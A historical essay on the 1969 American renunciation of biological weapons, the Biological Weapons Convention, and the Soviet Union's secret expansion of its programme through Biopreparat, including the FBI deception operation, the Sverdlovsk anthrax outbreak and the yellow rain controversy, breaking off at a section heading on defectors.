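On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would give up all lethal and incapacitating biological weapons. He said that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty and hoped that other nations would follow. He also used the decision for domestic politics. According to Wampler, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Nixon's predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it.

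Kissinger had told the British a day earlier, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The Soviet Union appears to have had no advance notice. The American and Soviet foreign ministers had discussed Moscow's own proposals for a ban that autumn, but Washington was still waiting for the review then. If so, Soviet officials were more likely to see the decision as propaganda when they learned of it.

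Nixon's announcement did not say whether toxins counted as biological weapons. Toxins are poisons that living organisms produce, such as the bacterial poison that causes botulism. The American stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of another bacterial toxin that incapacitates people. Kissinger ordered a second review in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, with a report due by mid-January 1970.

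DuBridge thought toxins were chemicals because they cannot reproduce, a view that would have allowed the United States to keep them. But the United States did not yet know how to make them by purely chemical means, so new stocks would have had to come from cultures of bacteria, much like the weapons it had just renounced. The Joint Chiefs wanted to retain the option of making toxins by either method, and the Defense Department was inclined to keep researching the chemical method. In February 1970 Nixon rejected both positions and renounced toxin weapons however they were made. If he had sided with the Chiefs, outsiders would have found it very hard to tell a permitted toxin plant from a forbidden germ weapons plant.

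### What the United States gave up and what it kept

*National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969) is Nixon's formal order for the November decisions. That order and the toxin decision left American forces in the following position.

| Weapon | Given up | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | All use, production and stocks | Research for defence, including research into offensive uses where defence required it |
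| Toxin | Production, stocks and use, even in retaliation | Research for defence |
| Chemical | First use of incapacitating agents, as well as of lethal ones | Stocks for retaliation, tear gas and herbicides |
| Nuclear | Nothing | Everything |

The chemical stocks totalled about 30,000 tons of agent, including 13,000 tons of mustard gas that Laird wanted to destroy. The government was in no hurry to give up the rest. Summaries by the Office of the Historian show that in 1972 several departments favoured a treaty that would ban the production and transfer of chemical weapons but let countries keep their existing stocks.

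By comparison, the biological programme was tiny. Wheeler told the council that the stockpile amounted to pounds rather than tons. He was presumably leaving out anti-crop agents, since the army had been making 16 tons of wheat rust a year at a cost of $800,000. The United States gave up less than it seemed to by destroying its stocks. The army had already stopped replacing old stocks during the review, and because all biological agents decay, continuing that halt would eventually have emptied the stores.

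The factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, mattered more. Wheeler said it could go into production within 30 days, but would take two to three years to reactivate if it closed. The Office of the Historian's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* argued for renunciation on the grounds that the United States could quickly make agents again if it kept a research base and the existing plant ready. A state that meant to deceive could easily have made an announcement on those terms. Converting the plant lengthened the delay from one month to at least two years, and was the largest sacrifice behind the signal.

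Even so, the signal was fairly weak. It showed that the United States saw little use for biological weapons, but a hostile government with the same nuclear arsenal and military advice might have given them up too, so it was poor evidence of American goodwill. It also did not show that the weapons were useless to everyone, and a Soviet planner who valued them more highly had no reason to adopt the American view.

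### The argument about poorer states

Renunciation may also have served American interests for reasons largely unrelated to the Soviet Union. Few countries can have nuclear weapons because they are so expensive and difficult to make. Biological weapons are much cheaper, and a 1964 CIA report found that even many less developed nations faced few obstacles to acquiring at least some biological or chemical capability. The United States had the world's strongest conventional and nuclear forces, so it stood to lose if mass killing became cheap. Calling biological weapons useless and giving them up might persuade other countries not to pursue them.

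Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* finds this a plausible motive but calls the resulting message misleading, because secret American trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a large scale. Bidgood and Revill also list fear that the weapons would spread among the likely reasons for the decision. The evidence that this concern influenced Nixon is weaker. The options paper he received for the November meeting gave four arguments for limiting the programme to research: nuclear deterrence, doubts about the weapons' effectiveness, the legal and escalatory risks of using them first, and protection against technological surprise. It did not list discouraging poorer states.

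If that was a motive, it made the renunciation more durable, since the United States would have gained from keeping its word whatever the Soviet Union did. It also made the official explanation harder to believe, because a Soviet analyst who knew something about the trials would have had reason to wonder why the Americans called the weapons worthless when they worked.

### Showing that it was true

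The council's staff had warned in October 1969 that a policy of purely defensive research would convince others only if the government also decided what to do with Pine Bluff and the stocks, and how open to make Fort Detrick, the army's main biological laboratory in Maryland. In December, DuBridge asked for good publicity for the destruction of the stocks so that the world would keep believing in the new policy.

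In July 1970 Laird sent Nixon a plan to destroy all biological agents, toxins and associated weapons, including 220 pounds of anthrax. The Defense Department would cut its biological research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million and hand over the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare.

Accounts differ on when the destruction took place. It was still a plan in July 1970, and by 6 August 1971 a New Zealand newspaper, the Press, reported in *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971) that the United States had begun to eliminate its stocks. Bidgood and Revill date the start to July 1971, which fits both documents and is more than a year and a half after the United States announced the destruction. The Soviet Union had already changed its position in the treaty talks by then, so the destruction itself cannot explain the change.

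As a form of demonstrative verification, the American government published more about its research and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, are sure that Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers followed the press coverage. Bidgood and Revill write that the minister accepted the invitation but that it is unclear what the Soviet government made of it. Sergei Rogov, a Russian academic, said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. He was recalling this long afterwards, and his account may reflect what the military later wanted people to think.

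A suspicious visitor would have had some grounds for doubt. Nixon's order permitted research into offensive uses where defence required it, and much of that work looks the same from outside as preparation for attack. In July 1970 Michael Guhin, who handled the subject on Kissinger's staff, reported that the White House did not know whether the Defense Department thought it still needed secret biological research. The first annual review, in February 1971, identified only one programme, on the characteristics of warning systems, that might need to stay secret.

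In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the CIA had kept a small store of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax and some shellfish toxin, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. The agency had earlier stockpiled such agents for assassinations, and the store was no substitute for a military arsenal. Still, a president could sincerely renounce a weapon while part of his government kept some of it, and inspectors could not have ruled this out by touring the empty factory at Pine Bluff.

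### Moscow changes its position

The British draft that Nixon endorsed covered only biological weapons. Britain had argued since 1968 that they would be easier to ban than chemical ones. The Soviet Union and its allies insisted on a single treaty for both, and many non-aligned countries agreed with them. The Soviet position had a propaganda advantage, because any discussion of chemical weapons drew attention to the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

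The Soviet Union did not formally change its position for more than a year after Nixon's announcement. American diplomats at the disarmament talks in Geneva reported signs of a possible shift in August 1970, but the Soviet delegation opened the 1971 session by repeating that chemical and biological weapons were inseparable. On 30 March 1971, it submitted a draft treaty banning only biological and toxin weapons. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, sent to Kissinger the same day, described the draft as a substantial move toward the American position and very similar to the British text. A week later, an official at the United Nations Office at Geneva (1971) wrote to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had pressed Kissinger to give up the weapons, that the Eastern countries had accepted the British and American view.

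The secretary of state, William Rogers, thought the Soviet Union had turned from propaganda to serious negotiation. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger passed this view on to Nixon and approved talks based on the Soviet draft. Both men thought the main attraction of a treaty was that it would "bind other countries to the position we have already adopted unilaterally". It would make the Soviet Union give up whatever biological weapons it had without requiring the United States to give up anything more, so the Americans could be flexible. They accepted a treaty without a separate article banning use, since a state without the weapons could not use them, but refused wording that implied a ban on tear gas.

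On 5 August 1971 the United States submitted a draft treaty in Geneva, and the Soviet Union and six allies submitted another. The Office of the Historian's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971) notes that the two drafts were identical except for the title of the Soviet-led version. In the Congressional Record, the chairman of the Senate's arms control subcommittee welcomed the result as a first step toward eliminating chemical weapons too. The treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature on 10 April 1972, and both countries signed.

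This looked like reciprocity to officials in Washington. The United States had acted first and asked for nothing in return. The Soviet Union had then dropped a long-held position in favor of one closer to the American view, and promised to give up the same weapons. Its promise went further than Nixon's because it would be legally binding.

But Moscow had other reasons to change its position. Guhin noted that the Soviet ambassador in Geneva had hinted it might change once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. He thought Moscow had assumed in its new draft that ratification was near. If he was right, Moscow was responding to Nixon's concession but also trading one of its own for another it still expected. But the Senate ratified neither the Protocol nor the BWC during Nixon's first term, according to the Office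 of the Historian's *Preface*. Bidgood and Revill add that both governments seem to have used the biological talks to advance the nuclear arms negotiations, which mattered more to them.

The Soviet Union had also conceded only a negotiating position. By dropping its demand for a single treaty, it lost a useful propaganda theme but gave up no laboratories or weapons. Every sign of reciprocity that Washington could cite in 1972 came from the Geneva conference, and American intelligence still knew very little about activity at Soviet biological sites.

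## The Soviet Union expands in secret, 1971–1992

When the Soviet Union signed the BWC, it had been working on biological weapons for more than forty years. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) traces the programme to a secret decree of 1928. The programme's first agents were natural germs of the kind that had caused devastating epidemics during the First World War and the Russian civil war. Hardly any other country had such a programme at the time. Leitenberg points out in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that neither Germany nor the United States was then an enemy, and the Americans did not start their own programme until 1943.

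American work did influence the programme later. After the war, Soviet officials read an article and a book by Theodor Rosebury, who had run a laboratory in the American wartime programme. Some former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author that these publications were the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. The Soviet military also learned from captured staff of Japan's wartime programme. It later developed weapons based on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

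By the late 1960s, the Soviet biological weapons programme had stalled. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later helped to run part of it, said it had been so unproductive that the military command considered closing it. Most senior defence officials thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and Khrushchev had banned biologists from teaching genetics and supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected it.

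Even so, the leadership had apparently not lost interest. Zilinskas quotes the historian and former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff, whose article *Polyakov's Run* (2000) describes a top-secret decree of 17 August 1967. The decree reviewed evidence of an extensive and successful American chemical and biological programme and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. Garthoff could not obtain the decree and found only a reference to it in the index of a closed archive. If his description is right, Soviet leaders called for a build-up two years before Nixon's announcement, in response to a real American programme.

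### The biologists' memorandum

The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov gave the programme its new direction. He became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970 and was soon one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body. Western researchers were then learning to cut and recombine DNA, and Soviet biology was far behind. Zilinskas infers that Ovchinnikov thought only a military argument would quickly get the money to catch up.

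In 1970 or 1971 Ovchinnikov sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum on using the new biology to make weapons. No copy is publicly available. The account of it comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, who had only heard about it from friends in the Academy. Pasechnik directed one of the programme's institutes before defecting to Britain in 1989. According to him, Ovchinnikov modelled the memorandum on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons and asked for a long-term commitment on a similar scale. In lecture slides posted online by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg dates the memorandum to 1971 and names three other biologists alongside Ovchinnikov.

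Ovchinnikov also needed support in the General Staff, which had the final say on new weapons. He got it from General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the biological programme since the 1950s and had to answer colleagues who wanted to end it. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened those sceptics, because the Americans had concluded that the weapons lacked military value. American restraint could therefore have led the General Staff to show restraint too, but Smirnov and Ovchinnikov won the argument.

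Accounts differ on when the Soviet Union decided to expand its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg writes that the Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971 and mentions a secret edict of 1971. The defence ministry did not order the creation of a new directorate to run the programme until January 1973. Most likely, Soviet leaders approved the expansion a few months before their diplomats signed the BWC in April 1972, and officials organised it afterwards. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons. The whole programme became illegal when the treaty came into force in March of that year.

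### A civilian front

The 1971 edict created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation in the Soviet biotechnology industry but reported to the defence ministry's new 15th Directorate. The industry made a good cover because it already produced medicines and food supplements using methods similar to those for making biological weapons. CISSM's slides show that several other parts of the government also contributed.

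| Body | Role | Main sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Military research, production and testing | Institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and a test island in the Aral Sea |
| Biopreparat | Research with the new genetics, and plants held ready for wartime production | Four main institutes, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and about 40 other sites |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Weapons against livestock and crops | Five institutes and several reserve plants |
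| Ministry of Health and Academy of Sciences | Supporting research | Four main institutes in the Academy |

The Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw the development of all Soviet weapons, supervised the whole programme.

Biopreparat had different cover stories for different people. Officials told local people that an institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15 percent of what it did. They told people who knew the work was secret that it was defensive. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that it was for attack. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 people had that clearance. Domaradskij thought, however, that anyone but a child would have understood what the work was for.

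Officials told scientists at the military institutes about the Biological Weapons Convention but said that the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that it had come into force but left out the articles that ban the weapons and require countries to destroy them.

### How large it was and what it could do

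Leitenberg estimates that the programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus the test island. But his slides list about 45 sites for Biopreparat alone, so the total depends on which supporting institutes and reserve factories one includes. The number of staff is even harder to establish. Vector's 4,200 employees included people doing civilian work and others whose managers never told them they were working on weapons, so a headcount overstates the number who knowingly made them.

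By one estimate, at least seven or eight reserve plants could together have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for a major war. That tonnage is what the Soviet Union could have produced, not what it had stockpiled.

Biopreparat's scientists aimed to alter known germs to make them harder to treat, vaccinate against or identify. Some of the altered germs were ready by 1990, but the military never stockpiled them. Its stores still held older agents, which scientists had developed by traditional selection. The defence ministry had been unenthusiastic about the new approach and had partly kept to the old one.

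The means of delivery were also limited. The Soviet Union had aerial bombs and spray tanks for medium-range bombers, but neither could reach any part of the United States except Alaska. Some published accounts report that it had a biological warhead for its SS-18 intercontinental missile, but *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, states that no such system was ever completed or tested.

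This makes the purpose of the weapons hard to establish. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a Soviet plan to follow a nuclear attack on American cities with plagues that would kill the survivors. The Soviet Union's actual weapons could not have done this, and Leitenberg concludes that they must have been meant for Europe and NATO forces there. But many of the scientists he and Zilinskas interviewed named China, which had fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969 and had far more people. If China was the main target, it mattered little whether the United States had biological weapons.

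### Four explanations for the expansion

Historians have proposed several motives, and each would make the expansion a different kind of answer to American restraint.

| Explanation | How American restraint mattered | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders saw a chance to gain an advantage | It left them without a competitor | Exploitation |
| They did not believe that the Americans had stopped | It failed to convince them | Mistrust, as in an assurance problem |
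| Biologists used a military argument to get money for genetics | Hardly at all | Indifference |
| The military and its industries carried on as before | Not at all | Indifference |

The secrecy is good evidence for the first explanation. A government that wants to deter an attack has to let its enemies know it can retaliate, but the Soviet Union hid its weapons completely. Zilinskas thinks surprise was part of their appeal, because other countries could not prepare defences against germs they did not know existed. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that Communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" to get credits and technology, but would continue their huge military programmes. Citing Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, Leitenberg calls the conduct of the foreign minister and the defence ministry "pure cynical deception".

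This evidence shows that Soviet leaders were willing to cheat, but not that the American withdrawal prompted them to. As Zilinskas reconstructs it, Ovchinnikov argued that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to make new weapons. This argument for keeping up with the United States would have been weaker if his audience had thought the Americans had given up biological weapons. The 1967 decree, if Garthoff described it correctly, also called for a build-up while the American programme was still running.

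### Whether Soviet officials believed the Americans

The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited at the Americans' invitation in August 1972 with a small group of officials, and later complained that the visit had been superficial. A reporter for *Science* noted that the conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the building much as the army had left it. The Americans missed a chance to reassure them, but the visit came too late to affect a decision that Soviet leaders had probably made the year before.

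Soviet officials had earlier reasons for suspicion. In 1970 an American military journal published a lead article on "ethnic weapons", which would harm some populations more than others. A similar article in a Soviet journal would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, so Soviet officers may have read the American article the same way. They could also dismiss the closing of the laboratories by assuming that the work had moved to universities and companies. The American army had placed hundreds of contracts with both before 1969.

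All the former weapons scientists interviewed by Zilinskas and his co-author had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks that military planners may have believed the claim, but that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known it was false because they saw the raw reports. The KGB presented no evidence at the briefings, and Soviet intelligence never found a site in the United States where this work was being done.

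Soviet public accusations are poor evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. CISSM's *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era* describes an almost continuous Soviet campaign from 1949 to 1988 that falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons. Central Committee papers from 1953 show that officials knew the Korean War charges were fraudulent. The government could also have invented a secret American programme to justify its own.

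Mistrust could still have influenced the decision if it was common among the officers who had to approve it. The GRU, or military intelligence, routinely exaggerated American capabilities in reports to the General Staff, and generals used these reports to win money for new weapons. An officer who doubted that the Americans had a secret programme would have had little evidence to offer. In this case, some of the false information came from the United States.

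### The American deception

The operation began with chemical weapons. Ramsay recounts in *Cold War Stories* that in 1959 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) arranged for an American army sergeant named Cassidy to attract the attention of a Soviet naval attaché. Cassidy became a double agent and passed false documents to the Soviets for years. The documents were meant to convince them that the United States had a large chemical weapons programme and to draw their chemists into fruitless research.

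From about 1965 the FBI and the army extended the deception to biological weapons, using Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer secretly working for the Americans, and other agents. At first they tried to mislead the Soviets about which germs the United States had chosen for its weapons. This was ordinary wartime-style deception, and it may have made Soviet scientists waste some effort.

After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, the FBI and the army kept the operation going and added a new claim, that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive biological programme. The rest of the government did not know about this. The claim contradicted the president's public promise while his officials were planning how to show the world that the promise was genuine.

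Others in the government learned of the operation by accident in 1971, when the FBI briefed a group of State Department officials and one of them alerted the National Security Council. The CIA then learned of it, and the operation stopped by the middle of the year. Kissinger chaired a committee that was supposed to oversee covert operations, but it did not cover some of the FBI's. Leitenberg's CISSM slides leave open whether the agents sent a last message to correct the story or stopped mentioning it. If they never corrected it, Soviet intelligence had no reason to drop the claim.

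In the belief model, the false claim was evidence against American restraint from a source the Soviets trusted, and it could easily have outweighed a tour of an empty factory. Garthoff argued that the deception may have spurred Moscow to develop more lethal agents. The timing is consistent with his argument, since the claim reached Soviet intelligence between late 1969 and mid-1971, when Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case, and the Central Committee approved the expansion soon afterwards. But the general idea that the Americans would cheat did not depend on the claim, and Soviet officials had been interested in a larger programme since at least 1967.

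Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish" but has found no sign that it changed Soviet policy. He found no mention of it in the available Central Committee papers or in any account of the 1971 memorandum, and none of the former Soviet scientists he asked had heard of it. This is only weak evidence against Garthoff's argument, because the papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, and the scientists were not cleared to see high-level intelligence. Polyakov's reports would have gone to the GRU and the General Staff, whose files on the subject are closed.

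The two men are also closer than this disagreement suggests. In their joint history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" and accept that it may have reinforced an existing belief, as FAS reports. The evidence probably shows only that the deception made Soviet mistrust easier to justify. Nobody has shown that the expansion depended on it.

The United States also seems to have helped the Soviet programme with genuine information. A Soviet bomblet, a small bomb scattered by a larger one, closely resembled an American design that had appeared in unclassified or declassified reports. Nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 also followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969. The first bomblet reports came out in the early 1960s, so this carelessness had nothing to do with Nixon's decision. But it shows that a government trying to be open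 about an abandoned weapon needs to publish evidence that it has stopped without publishing instructions that others could use.

### Money for genetics, and a programme nobody stopped

The third explanation has the most support from people who worked in the programme. Nearly all the former scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov did more than anyone else to win the government over. Several said that he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and money for the scientists he favoured. He is often quoted as saying that the Central Committee would refuse to fund ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon, though Zilinskas does not know whether the quotation is genuine.

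Later events are consistent with this account. In 1974 the government issued a second edict, this one public, to develop biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry. In 1985 Ovchinnikov told the American biologist Joshua Lederberg that he had won Brezhnev's personal backing to modernise Soviet biology, and mentioned its value for medicine and agriculture. The programme also produced a great deal of advanced biology while the army continued to store older agents, which suggests that research mattered more to the programme's founders than weapons did.

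But most of these witnesses were scientists, who knew much more about the Academy's politics than about the General Staff's, so they are more reliable on why biologists asked for the money than on why generals agreed to it. The biologists also had to describe a threat their audience found believable, so even a cynical request could succeed only because other people mistrusted the Americans.

Once the generals had agreed, little could stop them. Brezhnev disliked military questions and left them to the defence minister, according to Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet general interviewed after the Cold War. Vitaly Tsygichko, an analyst at the Academy, said that the military both defined the threats and chose the weapons to meet them, with almost no political oversight. Very few officials knew about the biological programme, because it had a higher classification than the nuclear one.

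The best evidence for the fourth explanation comes from the programme's last years. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, agreed to large cuts in missiles and tanks. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing how to destroy the biological stocks while keeping the rest of the programme. The officials in charge won repeated delays, and destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the United States. Documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all the previous Soviet denials, and that the foreign ministry withdrew the proposal.

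That May, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme that repeated the claim that the Americans were doing the same work. Hoffman calls the letter very selective and concludes that officials were lying to one another as well as to the outside world. Gorbachev denied the programme's existence to American and British leaders. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, publicly admitted that it had existed and ordered it to stop, but the defence ministry kept its institutes closed to outsiders. An organisation that could evade its own leaders for this long was unlikely to disband because a foreign president had set an example.

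Bureaucratic momentum explains the programme's survival much better than its growth. The military had considered closing it a few years before the expansion. None of the ministries that made Soviet weapons worked in modern biotechnology, so they had no factories or budgets in that field to protect. The expansion needed Ovchinnikov and Smirnov to start it, and it acquired institutes and plants with an interest in continuing it only afterwards.

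### Judging the Soviet answer

These explanations can be combined. Most plausibly, biologists proposed the expansion for their own reasons, Smirnov adopted it to save his programme, and mistrust of the Americans made it easy to justify. Pressure from the military and its industries then kept it going for two decades.

On this account, the Soviet Union would probably have expanded its programme even if Nixon had kept the American one, because a real American arsenal would have made it easier for Ovchinnikov and Smirnov to persuade the General Staff. The expansion therefore looks more like indifference to the American renunciation than exploitation of it, although a more convincing renunciation might have helped the officers who wanted to close the Soviet programme.

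The Soviet program was secret exploitation if judged by what the country gained, whatever the original motive. The treaty that followed Nixon's decision let the Soviet Union appear to have disarmed while it worked on germs that other countries had no reason to prepare for. The gain was probably modest, because the weapons could not reach most of the United States and the Americans still had their nuclear forces. European countries were more exposed, and Zilinskas judges that all the NATO members would have been poorly prepared for an attack with such weapons.

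This judgment rests on little evidence. The documents from the time of the decision are still secret, and FAS notes that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the programme. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has officially maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. Nobody outside the Russian government knows whom the weapons were meant for, whether the Central Committee ever discussed plans to use them, or what Brezhnev believed about the Americans. The GRU's reports from 1970 and 1971 would show whether the false American claim reached the people who made the decision.

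## Why the violation stayed hidden: weak intelligence and no inspections

The Soviet Union ran little risk of exposure when it broke the BWC, because no other country had the right to inspect its laboratories. Britain's first draft of the treaty, reprinted in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), did not propose routine inspections either, though it was stricter than the final treaty in other ways.

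| Subject | British draft, July 1969 | Treaty, April 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the weapons | Banned | No separate ban |
| Research aimed at producing them | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Doubts about another country | No duty to consult | Countries must consult and cooperate (Article V) |
| Complaint that a country has used them | The UN Secretary-General investigates at once and reports to the Security Council | Goes to the Security Council (Article VI) |
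| Complaint that a country is making them | Goes to the Security Council, which can ask the Secretary-General to investigate | Goes to the Security Council (Article VI) |
| Routine inspections | None | None |

In *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*, Sims (2001) blames the losses on private talks between American and Soviet diplomats from April to August 1971. At first no other Western country would co-sponsor the resulting American text. Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands did so in late September, after winning some changes. In November, a British minister called the draft "the best available compromise in the circumstances" and warned against reopening its wording (Hansard 1971).

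The complaint procedure had an obvious flaw because the Soviet Union, as a permanent member of the Security Council, could veto any action against itself. The permanent members also held that a vote to investigate might start a chain of events leading to enforcement, so the veto applied from the first step. Alva Myrdal of Sweden led an effort to exempt fact-finding from the veto, but the countries that had proposed amendments eventually withdrew them all.

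The British draft would not have exposed the Soviet programme either, because it provided for automatic investigation only of the use of biological weapons, not their production. A complaint about Soviet production would still have gone to the Security Council. Leitenberg writes in his slides for CISSM that the two superpowers deleted verification from the British text, but that text contained little verification.

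Kissinger explained to Nixon in 1971 why the government accepted this. Inspections could not work without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", and biological weapons were of questionable use anyway. Every agency therefore considered a complaint procedure the only attainable system, and good enough for these weapons. The objection to inspections is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Doubts about the weapons' usefulness justified settling for a complaint procedure only if Soviet leaders shared them.

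Sims adds that Nixon and Kissinger were in a hurry to finish the BWC before the last stage of the nuclear arms talks. The United States had also already given up its own biological weapons, so it had little left to offer in return for inspections.

### What Western intelligence saw before 1979

Without inspections, other countries had to rely on their intelligence services. According to FAS, Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge American intelligence on the programme to have been "relatively thin" before 1972 and "meager and often of dubious value" for the 1970s.

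American analysts failed to identify the Soviet biological test site on an island in the Aral Sea, even though they had evidence pointing to it. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* reports that captured German files had named the island as a biological test site, and that aerial photographs from 1957 showed buildings and security that fitted the description. In 1965 the analysts still declined to classify the island as a biological test site because its test grids were small and unlike those at known American and Soviet proving grounds, it had no sophisticated airstrip, and people lived on another island three miles away.

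In 1969 the CIA believed that the Soviet military was sceptical about biological weapons and kept some capacity to retaliate with them. Smithson calls this "far off the mark", citing Soviet plans to use the weapons in a total war. But most of what outsiders know about those plans comes from a defector's account of the 1980s, and many Soviet officers were sceptical in 1969, so the estimate may have been roughly right at the time. The more serious failure came afterwards, when Soviet policy changed and nobody in the West noticed for years.

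### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

The first strong evidence of a violation came from an accident. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk in the Urals, and at least 68 people died. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a vague report that October, but the CIA thought there was too little evidence to blame a weapons site.

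When more detailed reports appeared early in 1980, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city. The United States had collected this evidence at the time of the accident, but nobody had known to look for it. Petrovsky, the health minister who had toured the former American laboratory in 1972, had also gone to Sverdlovsk.

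The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (March 1980) concluded that the disease was probably pulmonary anthrax, caught by breathing in spores, and that the quantity released was too large for peaceful work. All but one of the American agencies saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but saw too little evidence of current production.

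The Soviet government said that people had eaten contaminated meat. By 1981 the United States had asked three times for an explanation under Article V, but Moscow repeated its story and considered its duty to consult fulfilled. In March 1980 the treaty's members had agreed that any of them could call an expert meeting open to all. Sims thinks the Americans should have called one over Sverdlovsk. A meeting would have put the Soviet story before many more experts, though the Soviet Union could still have kept them out of the city.

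The CIA also asked Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had pressed for the American renunciation, to examine its evidence. Because people went on dying for nearly two months, the agencies believed that some victims had inhaled spores and that others had later eaten infected meat. Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax, so he doubted the second-hand reports from Soviet doctors that the agencies relied on. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk told him that nothing extraordinary had happened there.

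Meselson later moved closer to the Soviet account. Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States in 1988, and he called their explanation "completely plausible". In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

Meselson could not test either explanation properly until Russia let him visit, in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Autopsy slides showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax. His team mapped where the victims had been and compared this with wind records. Nearly all the victims had been in a narrow band running southeast from Compound 19. Studies from the 1950s also showed that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness, so contaminated meat was not needed to explain the later deaths. Meselson published these findings in *Science* in November 1994. The intelligence agencies had been right about the airborne release but wrong to attribute the later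 deaths to contaminated meat.

The two sides still disagreed about how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, an amount that could have come from the defensive research that the BWC allows. The Defense Intelligence Agency had suggested as much as 10 kilograms, and Smithson gives about 100 grams. The amount matters less now, because people who had worked in the programme later said the spores came from a production line where maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

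### Yellow rain

American officials damaged their credibility on Sverdlovsk by making a separate accusation that did not hold up. In February 1982 a national intelligence estimate concluded that the Soviet Union had developed fungal poisons called trichothecenes and supplied them to Laotian and Vietnamese forces. It linked thousands of deaths to attacks with these poisons and other chemicals. The supposed weapon became known as "yellow rain".

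Wampler and Blanton write that investigators, including some who worked with Meselson, eventually found the yellow rain charge unsubstantiated. Leitenberg states in his CISSM slides that the Soviet programme did not produce toxins of the kind alleged. The Reagan administration had used yellow rain and Sverdlovsk together to argue that Moscow was breaking the treaty, so scientists who saw the yellow rain charge fail had reason to doubt the Sverdlovsk charge too.

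American intelligence on the Soviet programme improved during the 1980s. The agencies identified at least seven military sites and warned that Soviet scientists were trying to genetically alter germs. But Doug MacEachin, the CIA's head of arms control, said their estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times". By then the agencies were right about the main point, but they still could not convince sceptics, even within their own government.

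### The defectors

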